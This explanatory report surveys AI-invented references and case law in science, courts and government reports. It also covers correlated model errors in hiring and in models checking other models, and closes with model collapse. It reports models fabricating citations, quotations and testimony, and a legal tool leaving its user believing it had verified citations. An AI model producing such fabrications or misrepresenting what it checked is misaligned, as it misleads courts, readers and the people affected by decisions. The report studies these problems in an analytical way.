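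One possible explanation is paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. Topaz and colleagues found patterns that suggest their involvement. For example, two authors appeared together on 11 papers in one surgical journal, and those papers contained 15 invented references in total. But 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fakes, and Topaz told Retraction Watch that many of these were probably honest mistakes by authors who had not verified AI output. Paper mills can also use language models, so a rise in their output would not be a separate explanation.

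It is harder to explain why the steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues point to the 100 to 200 days that biomedical papers take to go from submission to print. But Zhao and colleagues found the same timing in preprints, which have no such delay. They suggest that researchers first used models to polish their prose, and that invented references became common once AI search tools and research assistants started to supply citations. If so, the rise depends more on what people use AI for than on how many people use it.

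Invented references could have become more common because more authors used models, because they used them more heavily within each paper, or because they checked less. Topaz and colleagues' figures help assess the second explanation. Between 2023 and early 2026, the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose about tenfold, while the average number in each affected paper rose only from a little over 1 to about 1.6. Most of the growth therefore came from more papers having the problem. This is consistent with more authors getting references from a model, though some of them may already have used one for other tasks.

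The share of submissions that arXiv's moderators reject has climbed since 2023, according to Data & Society, so the moderators have not become more lenient. No study has recorded how many references authors take from models, or how many they look up before submitting. Liang (2025) found more signs of AI writing in papers whose first authors post preprints often, while Zhao and colleagues found more invented references among authors with few earlier papers. This is indirect evidence that inexperienced authors may be worse at spotting fakes, and not simply heavier users of AI. The two studies measured experience differently, so this is only a possibility.

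Later data show no decline so far. Topaz and colleagues counted 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. In computer science, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-processing conferences held in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, checked suspicious references by hand at a computing education conference. They found 3 invented references in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers contained at least one.

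All of these papers came out by April 2026, so many were written in 2025 with older models. Current models invent less when they lack an answer, and many can search the web. The rate may already be falling in unpublished manuscripts. But models also improved throughout 2024 and 2025, and the number of invented references kept rising.

### When later papers repeat an invented reference

Scientists copied references without reading the cited papers long before chatbots existed. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) cites a 2003 analysis of repeated misprints, which concluded that authors had copied 70–90% of citations from other papers' reference lists. An invented reference can spread the same way.

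There are signs that some already do. The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references...* describes an article on surgery in which 18 of 30 references were fake. According to the university, whose researchers worked on the *Lancet* audit, other articles have since cited some of the invented work, and some of it appears in systematic reviews that doctors rely on. Zhao and colleagues also found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication but appear in papers' reference lists.

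In the clearest documented case of copying, *GhostCite* (2026) traces an invalid reference that appeared in 16 papers at major AI conferences and that Google Scholar lists as cited 220 times. The source seems to have been faulty citation data on OpenReview, a website that many conferences use for peer review. Authors evidently trusted the data and pasted it in. The error did not start with a language model, but authors could copy a reference from a chatbot in the same way.

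İlter acknowledges that it is still unknown how often papers copy invented references from one another. Two papers with the same invented reference may not have copied it, because their authors could have received it separately from the same model. İlter suggests tracing the odd combinations of title, authors and identifier that fakes contain, since these are unlikely to arise twice by chance. Copying would also make fakes harder to count, because under Zhao and colleagues' rules an invented title passes as real once three records mention it.

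### arXiv's ban and its cap on submissions

Until recently, authors rarely faced consequences for an invented reference. When Topaz and colleagues finished their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Two former medical journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argue that journals should retract any paper with an invented reference, partly because this would make authors check more carefully. Topaz prefers a correction when one or two invented references don't affect the findings.

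arXiv has chosen a severe penalty. On 14 May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced that authors would face a one-year ban if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a model's output. Invented references count as evidence, as do leftover remarks from the chatbot, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. The ban generally applies to every listed author, but a section chair must confirm it and authors can appeal, according to The Next Web. After the year is up, some authors will have to show that a reputable journal or conference has accepted their work before arXiv takes it. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv regards this as stricter enforcement of existing rules.

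The ban makes the consequences of missing an invented reference much worse for an author, while looking up a reference still takes only a few minutes. It should therefore encourage authors to check, provided that they expect arXiv to catch what they miss. arXiv relies on a detection program and complaints from readers, so false alarms matter here too. An author whose genuine source is missing from the databases may need the right of appeal.

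The second measure, in force since 1 October 2026, limits each person to two arXiv submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions had nearly doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they generated almost 9,000 support requests. Even if the share of invented references had stayed the same, that growth would have nearly doubled their number.

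The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large team can avoid it by taking turns, as the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) points out. Avasthi (2026) objects that it ties the pace of published science to the time volunteer moderators have, however much good research people are doing. It is also poorly suited to stopping invented references, because they are scattered over many papers by many authors, and someone who posts a single paper with two fakes will never reach the limit. The cap could still help indirectly by giving moderators more time for each submission.

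In the first month under the cap, submissions rose another 4% to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen faster without the cap.

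## Invented authorities in courts and government reports

Few readers of a scientific paper have a reason to look up its references, but a lawyer who cites a nonexistent case faces an opponent whose job is to find weaknesses in the argument. Courts also publish many of their rulings, so outsiders can count some of the errors that opponents and judges catch.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. According to Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and supplied copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and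 their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to every judge named on a fake opinion. He penalised them both for the original error and for failing to correct the record promptly.

Castel attached one of the fake opinions to his ruling. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal databases, at first imported the fake opinion's full text, with links to other fake cases. Both removed the text within days and added disclaimers. By June 2026 only one other court had cited the fake case, and it did so to describe the danger. The quick correction may have stopped this error from spreading.

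### What the main database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started his database in April 2025 because he could find little data on how common the problem was. It lists rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false material from a model. It excludes cases in which only an opponent made that accusation, but includes some rulings in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

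The entries cover misrepresentation as well as fabrication. Of the 50 most recent rulings that Charlotin listed at the end of May 2026, 42 involved at least one invented item, usually a case. Six involved only false quotations or misstated sources, and two gave no details. In February, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit remarked that the problem now often takes these subtler forms (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). False quotations and misstated sources are harder to catch than an invented case, so they may be more common in filings than in the database.

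The database had 116 cases when Willison (2025) wrote about it in May 2025. It had 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the entries in October and counted the US cases involving lawyers. There were 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to that point.

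But the number of new cases worldwide has started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. The count for the fourth quarter was 117, with more than five weeks left.

Part of this fall is probably due to a delay in finding rulings. By Robert's figures, courts would have issued about 1,700 of the listed rulings by the end of May, if those in the second quarter were evenly spread. The database contained only 1,522 then, so Charlotin must have added about a tenth of them later. If the third-quarter count also grew by a tenth, it would reach about 414, still below the first two quarters. The decline therefore looks real but smaller than in the raw figures, and the fourth quarter is too recent to judge.

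Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found no steady improvement up to late 2025. They gave the same 92 legal drafting requests to eight generations of the model that ChatGPT offered free users. A citation counted as invented if the case did not exist or its reference number belonged to a different case. The rate of invented citations fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.2% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1.

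The newer models also cited more cases per document. If a document has ten citations, each with an independent chance of being invented, the chance of at least one fake is 12% at GPT-4o's rate and 49% at GPT-5.1's. These results show that progress on this fault has not been steady. They are still compatible with Charlotin's explanation, because the fall in rulings began after GPT-5.1's release and newer models may do better.

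### Who gets caught

Of the 1,492 US entries that Vaquill counted in the database, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. In the barrister Matthew Lee's separate UK collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), which also includes suspected and disputed incidents, people without lawyers account for 64 of the 100 entries and lawyers for 18. Liu and colleagues point out that people without lawyers have the most to gain from AI, but they often don't know that it can invent cases, and they can't search the commercial databases that would reveal a fake.

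Most of the lawyers work in small practices. In Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford analysis of 114 US cases up to October 2025, half of the 129 firms and offices involved were solo practices, and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Most of the profession works in such firms, so these figures don't show that small firms are more careless. Small firms may also have less help with checking. The sample also included two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that prominent firms were still filing such errors in April 2026.

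Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's cases named the AI tool, and about half of those involved ChatGPT. Vaquill found a named tool in 117 US lawyer entries, and roughly 30 to 40 of those mentioned a product made for lawyers. In *Farris*, a federal appeal, a lawyer had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal companies.

A legal product can mislead its user about what it has checked. Lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that eight court filings contained nonexistent authorities, according to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*. The lawyer who used the tool wrongly believed that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and that it checked citations itself. Companies' advertising may encourage such beliefs. Charlotin also tracks what legal technology companies promise about hallucinations, and he found that most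 of the main companies had exaggerated and later backed away from their claims, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

### Prosecutors and judges

An invented authority can do more damage when the state relies on it. In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited a made-up case to the High Court, according to a November 2026 Guardian report quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). The case reportedly came from an AI answer to an internet search, and two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". In the US, a federal judge rebuked the Justice Department in July for a filing that cited a nonexistent case and had probably been drafted with AI, according to Raw Story's *Todd Blanche reamed by Trump judge after using AI* (2026).

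A model can also invent the facts of a case. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT made up police testimony in the appeal. A search of published cases would not reveal invented testimony, so someone has to compare the filing with the trial record.

Judges have made the same mistake, and by April 2026 the database included 16 of them, according to a revised version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). One judge blocked a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges, in orders that cited fabricated parties, invented quotations and a nonexistent case. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that on 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit cancelled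 the judge's preliminary injunction and ordered another judge to take over.

Charlotin lists both a lawyer and a judge as having relied on false material in *H. C. v. Contreras*, a California case from May 2026, which suggests that the judge missed an error in the lawyer's filing and repeated it in the ruling. An appeal court reversed the judgment.

### Why the count is not an error rate

Charlotin thinks there are not many cases, all things considered. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) makes a similar point by comparing the 719 cases then in the database with the enormous number of lawsuits Americans file each year. But most lawsuits probably involve little or no AI, so it would be more useful to compare the cases with the number of filings that people drafted with a model's help, which nobody knows.

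The closest estimate comes from *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), which looked for signs of AI writing in US federal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. It covered only two large categories of cases in which people represented themselves. Among complaints written without a court form after ChatGPT's release, 13.9% had a style typical of AI, beyond the share that the same test flagged in older complaints. A style test can't prove that anyone used AI, and it will miss people who used it only for research.

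Cohen-Sasson also found that plaintiffs without lawyers now file about 6,400 federal civil cases a quarter, excluding prisoners' petitions, up from about 4,200 before ChatGPT. If a model drafted one in ten of these complaints, that would be about 2,600 a year, not counting later filings, state cases or filings by lawyers. The database has 885 US entries for people without lawyers over more than three years. So courts have probably noticed invented cases in only a minority of AI-assisted filings, which gives some support to Charlotin's view. This comparison doesn't measure how many filings contain invented cases that nobody noticed.

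The count also depends on how hard people look. Judges and opposing lawyers now know about the problem, and Charlotin receives tips and uses automated searches, so he probably finds a larger share of rulings than he would have in 2023. Even so, totals differ between collections. At the start of June 2026 he had 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had put a warning on 889 and Westlaw on 797. The gap was widest in state courts, where Charlotin had about 340 cases and Westlaw 152. None of these collections includes fakes that everyone missed or that a judge ignored without comment.

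Researchers could get a better measure by taking a random sample of filings and looking up every citation, as others have done for scientific papers. The sample should include filings from before 2022 as a baseline. Comparing the fakes in the sample with those that the courts mentioned would show what share gets caught. To estimate an error rate for AI-assisted work, researchers would also have to ask the filers, in confidence, whether they had used a model.

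Oliver Roberts has proposed that US courts report every AI-related sanction to a central office, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). That would make the count of caught errors more complete but provide no information about undetected errors.

Software could make the sampling easier, though people would have to confirm its results. Liu and colleagues planted errors in extracts from real legal briefs and had a GPT-5 agent search for them. The agent found 84% of the errors, but its overall score implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. That share would be higher in ordinary filings, where errors are rarer.

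### Sanctions and whether they deter

Many rulings end with a warning. Only five of the 50 rulings from late May 2026 imposed a financial penalty, although some cases were still open. Among the 587 US lawyer entries that Vaquill counted, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 listed a dollar amount. The median amount was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. These amounts include both fines and payments towards an opponent's legal costs.

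Judges can also suspend lawyers. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeal court, barred lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. It said a lighter penalty might have been enough if they had admitted using AI and apologised when they corrected the filing. Courts have made similar remarks in other cases. This gives lawyers a reason to be honest once someone finds an error, but does less to make them check their filings beforehand.

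A typical fine may be too small to make checking citations worth the cost. Suppose that looking up ten citations takes an hour of a lawyer's time, worth $300, and that a court catches half of the filings that contain a fake citation and fines the lawyer $3,000 each time. At GPT-5.1's error rate, the check saves about $740 in expected fines. At GPT-4o's lower rate, it saves about $175, less than the $300 it costs. Suspension and public embarrassment are probably stronger reasons to check than the fine, at least for lawyers who think they might get caught.

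Some lawyers repeat the mistake even after a court has caught them. Scientific American reports that an Alabama lawyer promised it would not happen again, then cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case, including one with four in 30 days. Liu and colleagues argue from the growing number of cases that sanctions have not worked. But use of AI was growing too, and lawyers who started checking after reading about *Mata* don't appear in any database. The number of cases declined in 2026 while models were improving and penalties were getting harsher, so the decline can't show how much either contributed.

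### Rules that make lawyers vouch for their citations

US lawyers were already responsible for what they sign, but many courts have added rules about AI. Judges have issued more than 100 orders on the subject, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, and some of these orders ban AI-written filings or require lawyers to disclose AI use. A lawyer quoted in heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* says disclosure has little practical use because standard office software for lawyers now includes AI, so almost every document would need a label.

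Newer rules concern the citations themselves, whatever tool produced them. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Texas has proposed a similar rule that also covers quotations and holdings, and California's State Bar wants its rule on honesty towards courts to include a duty to verify, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI and decided against it.

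Certification should help with lawyers who forget to check or hope that nobody will notice. It will do less for someone like State Farm's lawyer, who thought that the software had already checked. Comparing random samples of Florida filings from before and after the new rule would show whether certification works. Shay Elbaum has proposed also making filers attach a copy of any unpublished case they cite, so that they would have to find it first. The lawyers in *Mata* did supply copies, all of them fake, but an opponent or judge can examine a fake opinion more easily than a bare reference.

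### Reports written for governments

No opposing lawyer checks a government report, so errors tend to surface after publication, if at all. Willison noted that in 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to partly refund the Australian government for a A$440,000 report, and admitted using generative AI to help produce it. The report reviewed an automated system that penalises welfare recipients who miss requirements such as appointments. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published version credited a colleague with a book she had not written. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report but kept its recommendations.

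In a case more directly tied to a decision, West Midlands Police in England supported a 2025 ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv's fans at a football match in Birmingham. The force's evidence mentioned an earlier match between the club and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable at first told MPs examining the ban that the force did not use AI. In January 2026, two months after the Birmingham match, he corrected this and said the false match had come from Microsoft Copilot. The force had also given other reasons for the ban, so it is unclear whether the error changed the decision.

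Both errors were discovered because an outsider had the knowledge or authority to question a public document. Rudge recognised a colleague's name, and MPs could demand an explanation from the police. Errors in a report that attracted less interest, or that the government never published, might have gone unnoticed.

### Who has a reason to look

These settings differ in who gains from finding an error, when that person sees the document, and who loses if the error gets through.

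| Document | Who has a reason to check | When | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court filing | The opposing side, then the judge | Usually before the ruling | The client, the opponent and the court |
| Judge's ruling | The losing side | On appeal, often months later | The losing side and people in later cases |
| Scientific paper | Reviewers and editors, who seldom look up references | Before publication, or by chance afterwards | Readers who rely on it |
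| Government report | Outside experts, journalists and politicians | After publication, often after the decision | Taxpayers and the people affected by the policy |
| Internal office document | The recipient, if the task matters to them | Often never | Customers, applicants and colleagues |

An opposing party may check a filing more than once. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants told the court in January 2026 that the other side's brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal claims. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The defendants checked the corrected version and wrote to the court again. A colleague who has pointed out one mistake in a memo is much less likely to check the corrected version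 so closely.

This protection is weaker when the opponent has no lawyer or also relies on AI. In June 2026 a US judge removed the lawyers on both sides of a case after finding that all of them had used AI to argue it, according to *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026). Checking also takes the opponent time, even when the court later makes the other side pay.

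Most office documents have no reader who, like an opponent in court, is motivated to look for errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a study that found service workers skipped checks mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. The person harmed by an error may not see the document. If a model's summary leaves out half of an applicant's experience, for example, the applicant will probably receive only a rejection, with nothing to check.

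## When many workplaces rely on the same few models

An applicant rejected because of a faulty summary can apply elsewhere, but that helps only if the next employer doesn't make the same mistake.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, a good applicant who applies to all ten has a 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, chance of being rejected by all of them. That chance rises to 10% if all ten employers use the same model and copy its errors.

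| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Good applicants with at least one | 651 | 100 |
| Good applicants with ten | almost certainly none | 100 |

An audit of any single employer would find the same 10% error rate in both cases. Which case is worse depends on how the harm adds up for each person. If every wrongful rejection wasted £50 of an applicant's time, the total would be £50,000 either way. But shared errors do more harm in hiring, because someone with nine offers loses little by missing the tenth, while someone with none may be out of work for months. Shared errors do less harm when a single mistake does all the damage. If ten offices have to process a resident's form and a mistake by any of them stops her payment, independent errors stop 65% of payments and shared errors only 10%.

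Recruiters can restore some of the protection. If each independently overturns half of the model's wrongful rejections, only about one in 1,000 of the applicants it misjudged will be rejected by all ten employers. If they overturn only one in ten, 35% will. The second case is plausible, since people in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues followed a biased tool up to 90% of the time.

### Why firms might all choose the same model

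A shared algorithm can make hiring worse overall even if it is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In a simple example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is suitable. A recruiter ranks the suitable candidate first 60% of the time, and otherwise puts her second or third with equal probability. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time. The firms choose in turn.

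With recruiters, the first firm hires the suitable candidate 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's recruiter, who has made her own ranking, picks the suitable candidate from the remaining two 70% of the time. The chance that one of the firms hires the suitable candidate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 88%. With the algorithm, the first firm succeeds 70% of the time. When it fails, the second firm uses the same faulty ranking, in which the suitable candidate comes next only half the time. The chance is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 85%.

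Each firm still has a reason to use the algorithm. If the firms choose in random order, each has a 44% chance of hiring the suitable candidate when both use recruiters. A firm that switches to the algorithm alone raises its chance to 50.5% and leaves its rival with 40.5%. The rival can then improve its chance by switching too, which leaves both firms at 42.5%, below the 44% they had with recruiters.

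The loss in this example is small, and it may be small in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on how much welfare can be lost to such choices in one model of a hiring market, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk overall.

A small total loss can still fall heavily on a few people. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that one employer's arbitrary rule may wrong nobody, because applicants can go elsewhere, but the same rule at every employer shuts some people out for no good reason. The rule need not involve race or sex. For example, a model might mark down anyone who lists a career break before their education, and an audit that changed only the names would not detect this.

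*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) proposes measuring this as the ratio of the number of people whom every system fails to the number expected if the failures were independent. In the paper's experiments, sharing training data reliably raised the ratio, while building systems on the same underlying model had mixed effects.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Different models often make the same errors, so an employer that chooses a different model from its competitors may still share their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across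 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to almost every question they both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them. Some of the agreement among good models may be harmless, because if the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models will be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

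Those models are now at least a year and a half old, but newer tests have produced similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, using 20 models' ratings of real résumés. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers each chose a quarter of applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If they all used one model, 75% would get none, because every employer would interview the same people. When each employer used a model picked at random, about 20% got none, far fewer than with a single model but far more than with random choices. Some of those people were probably a poor match for the job, so not all of them were wrongly rejected.

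The results were different when each employer had one job to fill, so that the same number of people found work whichever models the employers used. When employers shared a model, the applicants it rated highest had several offers to choose from, and applicants who found work got jobs they had ranked higher. Employers did worse because they hired fewer of the candidates whom human raters had scored highest. They did best when they used recent models from several companies. Those models' errors coincided more than those of a random mix, but their greater accuracy made up for the lost variety.

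*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) has the first data on the results that the same real applicants got from deployed algorithms at several employers. The employers used screening models from the company pymetrics, and 42 of these models each served more than one employer. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. Whether that is more than chance would produce depends on the rejection rate for each position. Independent decisions would produce about 4% if each position turned away 72% of applicants, but only 0.1% if each turned away half. The researchers report that the rejections coincided systematically more than independent decisions would have.

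This is good evidence that decisions coincide, but weaker evidence that errors do, because ten careful recruiters would also reject some of the same unsuitable people. But in a simulation, each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one pymetrics model, so the people rejected ten times were not hopeless candidates by the company's own standards.

### Using one model to check another

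Shared errors also weaken a popular safeguard, in which one model checks another's work. If two models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. With independent errors, both accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%, and with 0.26, 8.2%.

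Those correlations come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. The study tested 15 open-weight models, and this part of it used their internal activity instead of their written answers. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in pairs from different families. With a second way of reading the activity, pairs from different families did slightly worse. Choosing a more accurate checker helps more than choosing one from a different family. In the example above, cutting each model's error rate from 20% to 15% would reduce shared errors from 9.8% to 6.8%, even if the correlation stayed at 0.36.

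When the researchers used written answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The test paired every claim with its opposite, so half the claims were false, far more than in a normal memo. If only one claim in ten were false, about 6% of the claims that the same two models both accepted would be false.

The pairing can also reveal some shared errors when nobody knows the correct answer. If two models both accept that a trial had more than 200 participants and that it had 200 or fewer, they must share at least one error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, nobody can tell from their answers alone that they are wrong.

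Adding more checkers helps less than their number suggests. If n models' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their combined judgment is worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The traffic-light warnings that helped doctors spot bad advice relied on three models. If those models' errors were as closely related, they were worth about 1.7 votes.

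A panel of models can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and instructions were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they did better than any one alone. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-model jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Shared errors only partly explain the majority's lower score, since weaker models could also outvote the best one.

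Correlated errors can also distort measured error rates. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. Error rates may therefore be too low when a model grades the answers without a list of correct answers or a comparison with human graders.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit over a shared hiring tool is against Workday, which says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none, and that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Some rejections allegedly arrived within an hour of his application and outside office hours, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday,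 Inc.*

No court has found that the tools discriminate. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let claims of disparate impact continue, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever its purpose. In May 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) applies a standard close to plausibility and relies mainly on the plaintiffs' allegations. It mainly let the plaintiffs notify other applicants, and more than 15,000 people have since joined.

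In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked the judge to break up the age group, as Bot Mutiny reported in *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

Much of the argument is about whether employers that share a supplier also share its errors. In her 2025 order, Judge Lin reasoned that the system's effect on older applicants is a common question, however much weight each employer gives to its recommendations. Workday replies that two companies built the three disputed features on different data, and that each customer decides whether to enable them and how to configure them. It also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same silence and rejections from 112 employers that had enabled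 a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. If so, the rejections alone can't show that the features caused them.

A long run of rejections is weak evidence in any case. According to figures that the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) repeated in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate...*, people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024, about 13 for every job offer. An applicant with a 2% chance of success each time would have a 13% chance of 100 rejections in a row.

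Workday's general denial also does not fully answer the claim. The company told Fortune (2025) that its tools look only at qualifications and are "not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics". But a tool can disadvantage a group without identifying it, as the audits of dialect showed. Mobley's résumé names Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could signal his race. Only comparing outcomes for similar applicants could establish whether naming the college made a difference.

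### When generated text becomes training data

Errors can also spread from one model to the next, most directly when developers train a new model on an older one's output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second on the first one's output, and repeated the process. The text got steadily worse, and by the ninth generation a passage about church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

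When models learn from other models' output, facts and kinds of writing that are already scarce in the data are the most likely to disappear. Suppose a dialect word appears in three of 10,000 documents, and a perfect model generates 10,000 new ones, each with the same three-in-10,000 chance of containing the word. There is a 5% chance that none of them contains it. For a word that appears in only one of the original documents, the chance is 37%. Later models trained only on the new documents could not relearn a missing word.

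The result depends heavily on discarding the human text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of it in each round, the decline was minor. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) added each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing it. In a simple mathematical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, but accumulation keeps it below about 1.64 times its first value. The ith generation's text makes up only 1/i of the data, so its contribution to the squared error shrinks as 1/i². The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64. Experiments with small language models showed the same pattern.

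Accumulation is closer to what happens on the internet, where old pages mostly stay up. Later papers differ on how much risk remains. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, in *Strong Model Collapse*, showed mathematically that even a small, constant share of generated text can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, reply that researchers use "model collapse" in eight senses, and that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions.

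Models have become much better at factual questions even though the web contains far more generated text than it did in 2023, so a general collapse is not under way. Models could still be losing rare words and facts without it showing in their overall accuracy. Keeping human-written text in the training data also does not remove a particular falsehood, such as an invented reference, from the generated text alongside it.

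### When people pick up a model's bias

People can also pass on a model's bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2024) asked people whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Participants answered "more sad" about 53% of the time, and an algorithm trained on their answers did so 65% of the time. Training can exaggerate a slight bias like this because a program that always gives the most likely answer will label every ambiguous set sad, even if people did so only 53% of the time.

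New participants then judged the faces and saw the algorithm's answers. When its answer differed from theirs, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and by the end they called about 56% of the sets sad, up from half. When the differing answer came from a person, they changed theirs only about a tenth of the time. In another experiment, people who had seen AI-generated pictures of financial managers, most of them White men, became more likely to pick a White man as a probable financial manager.

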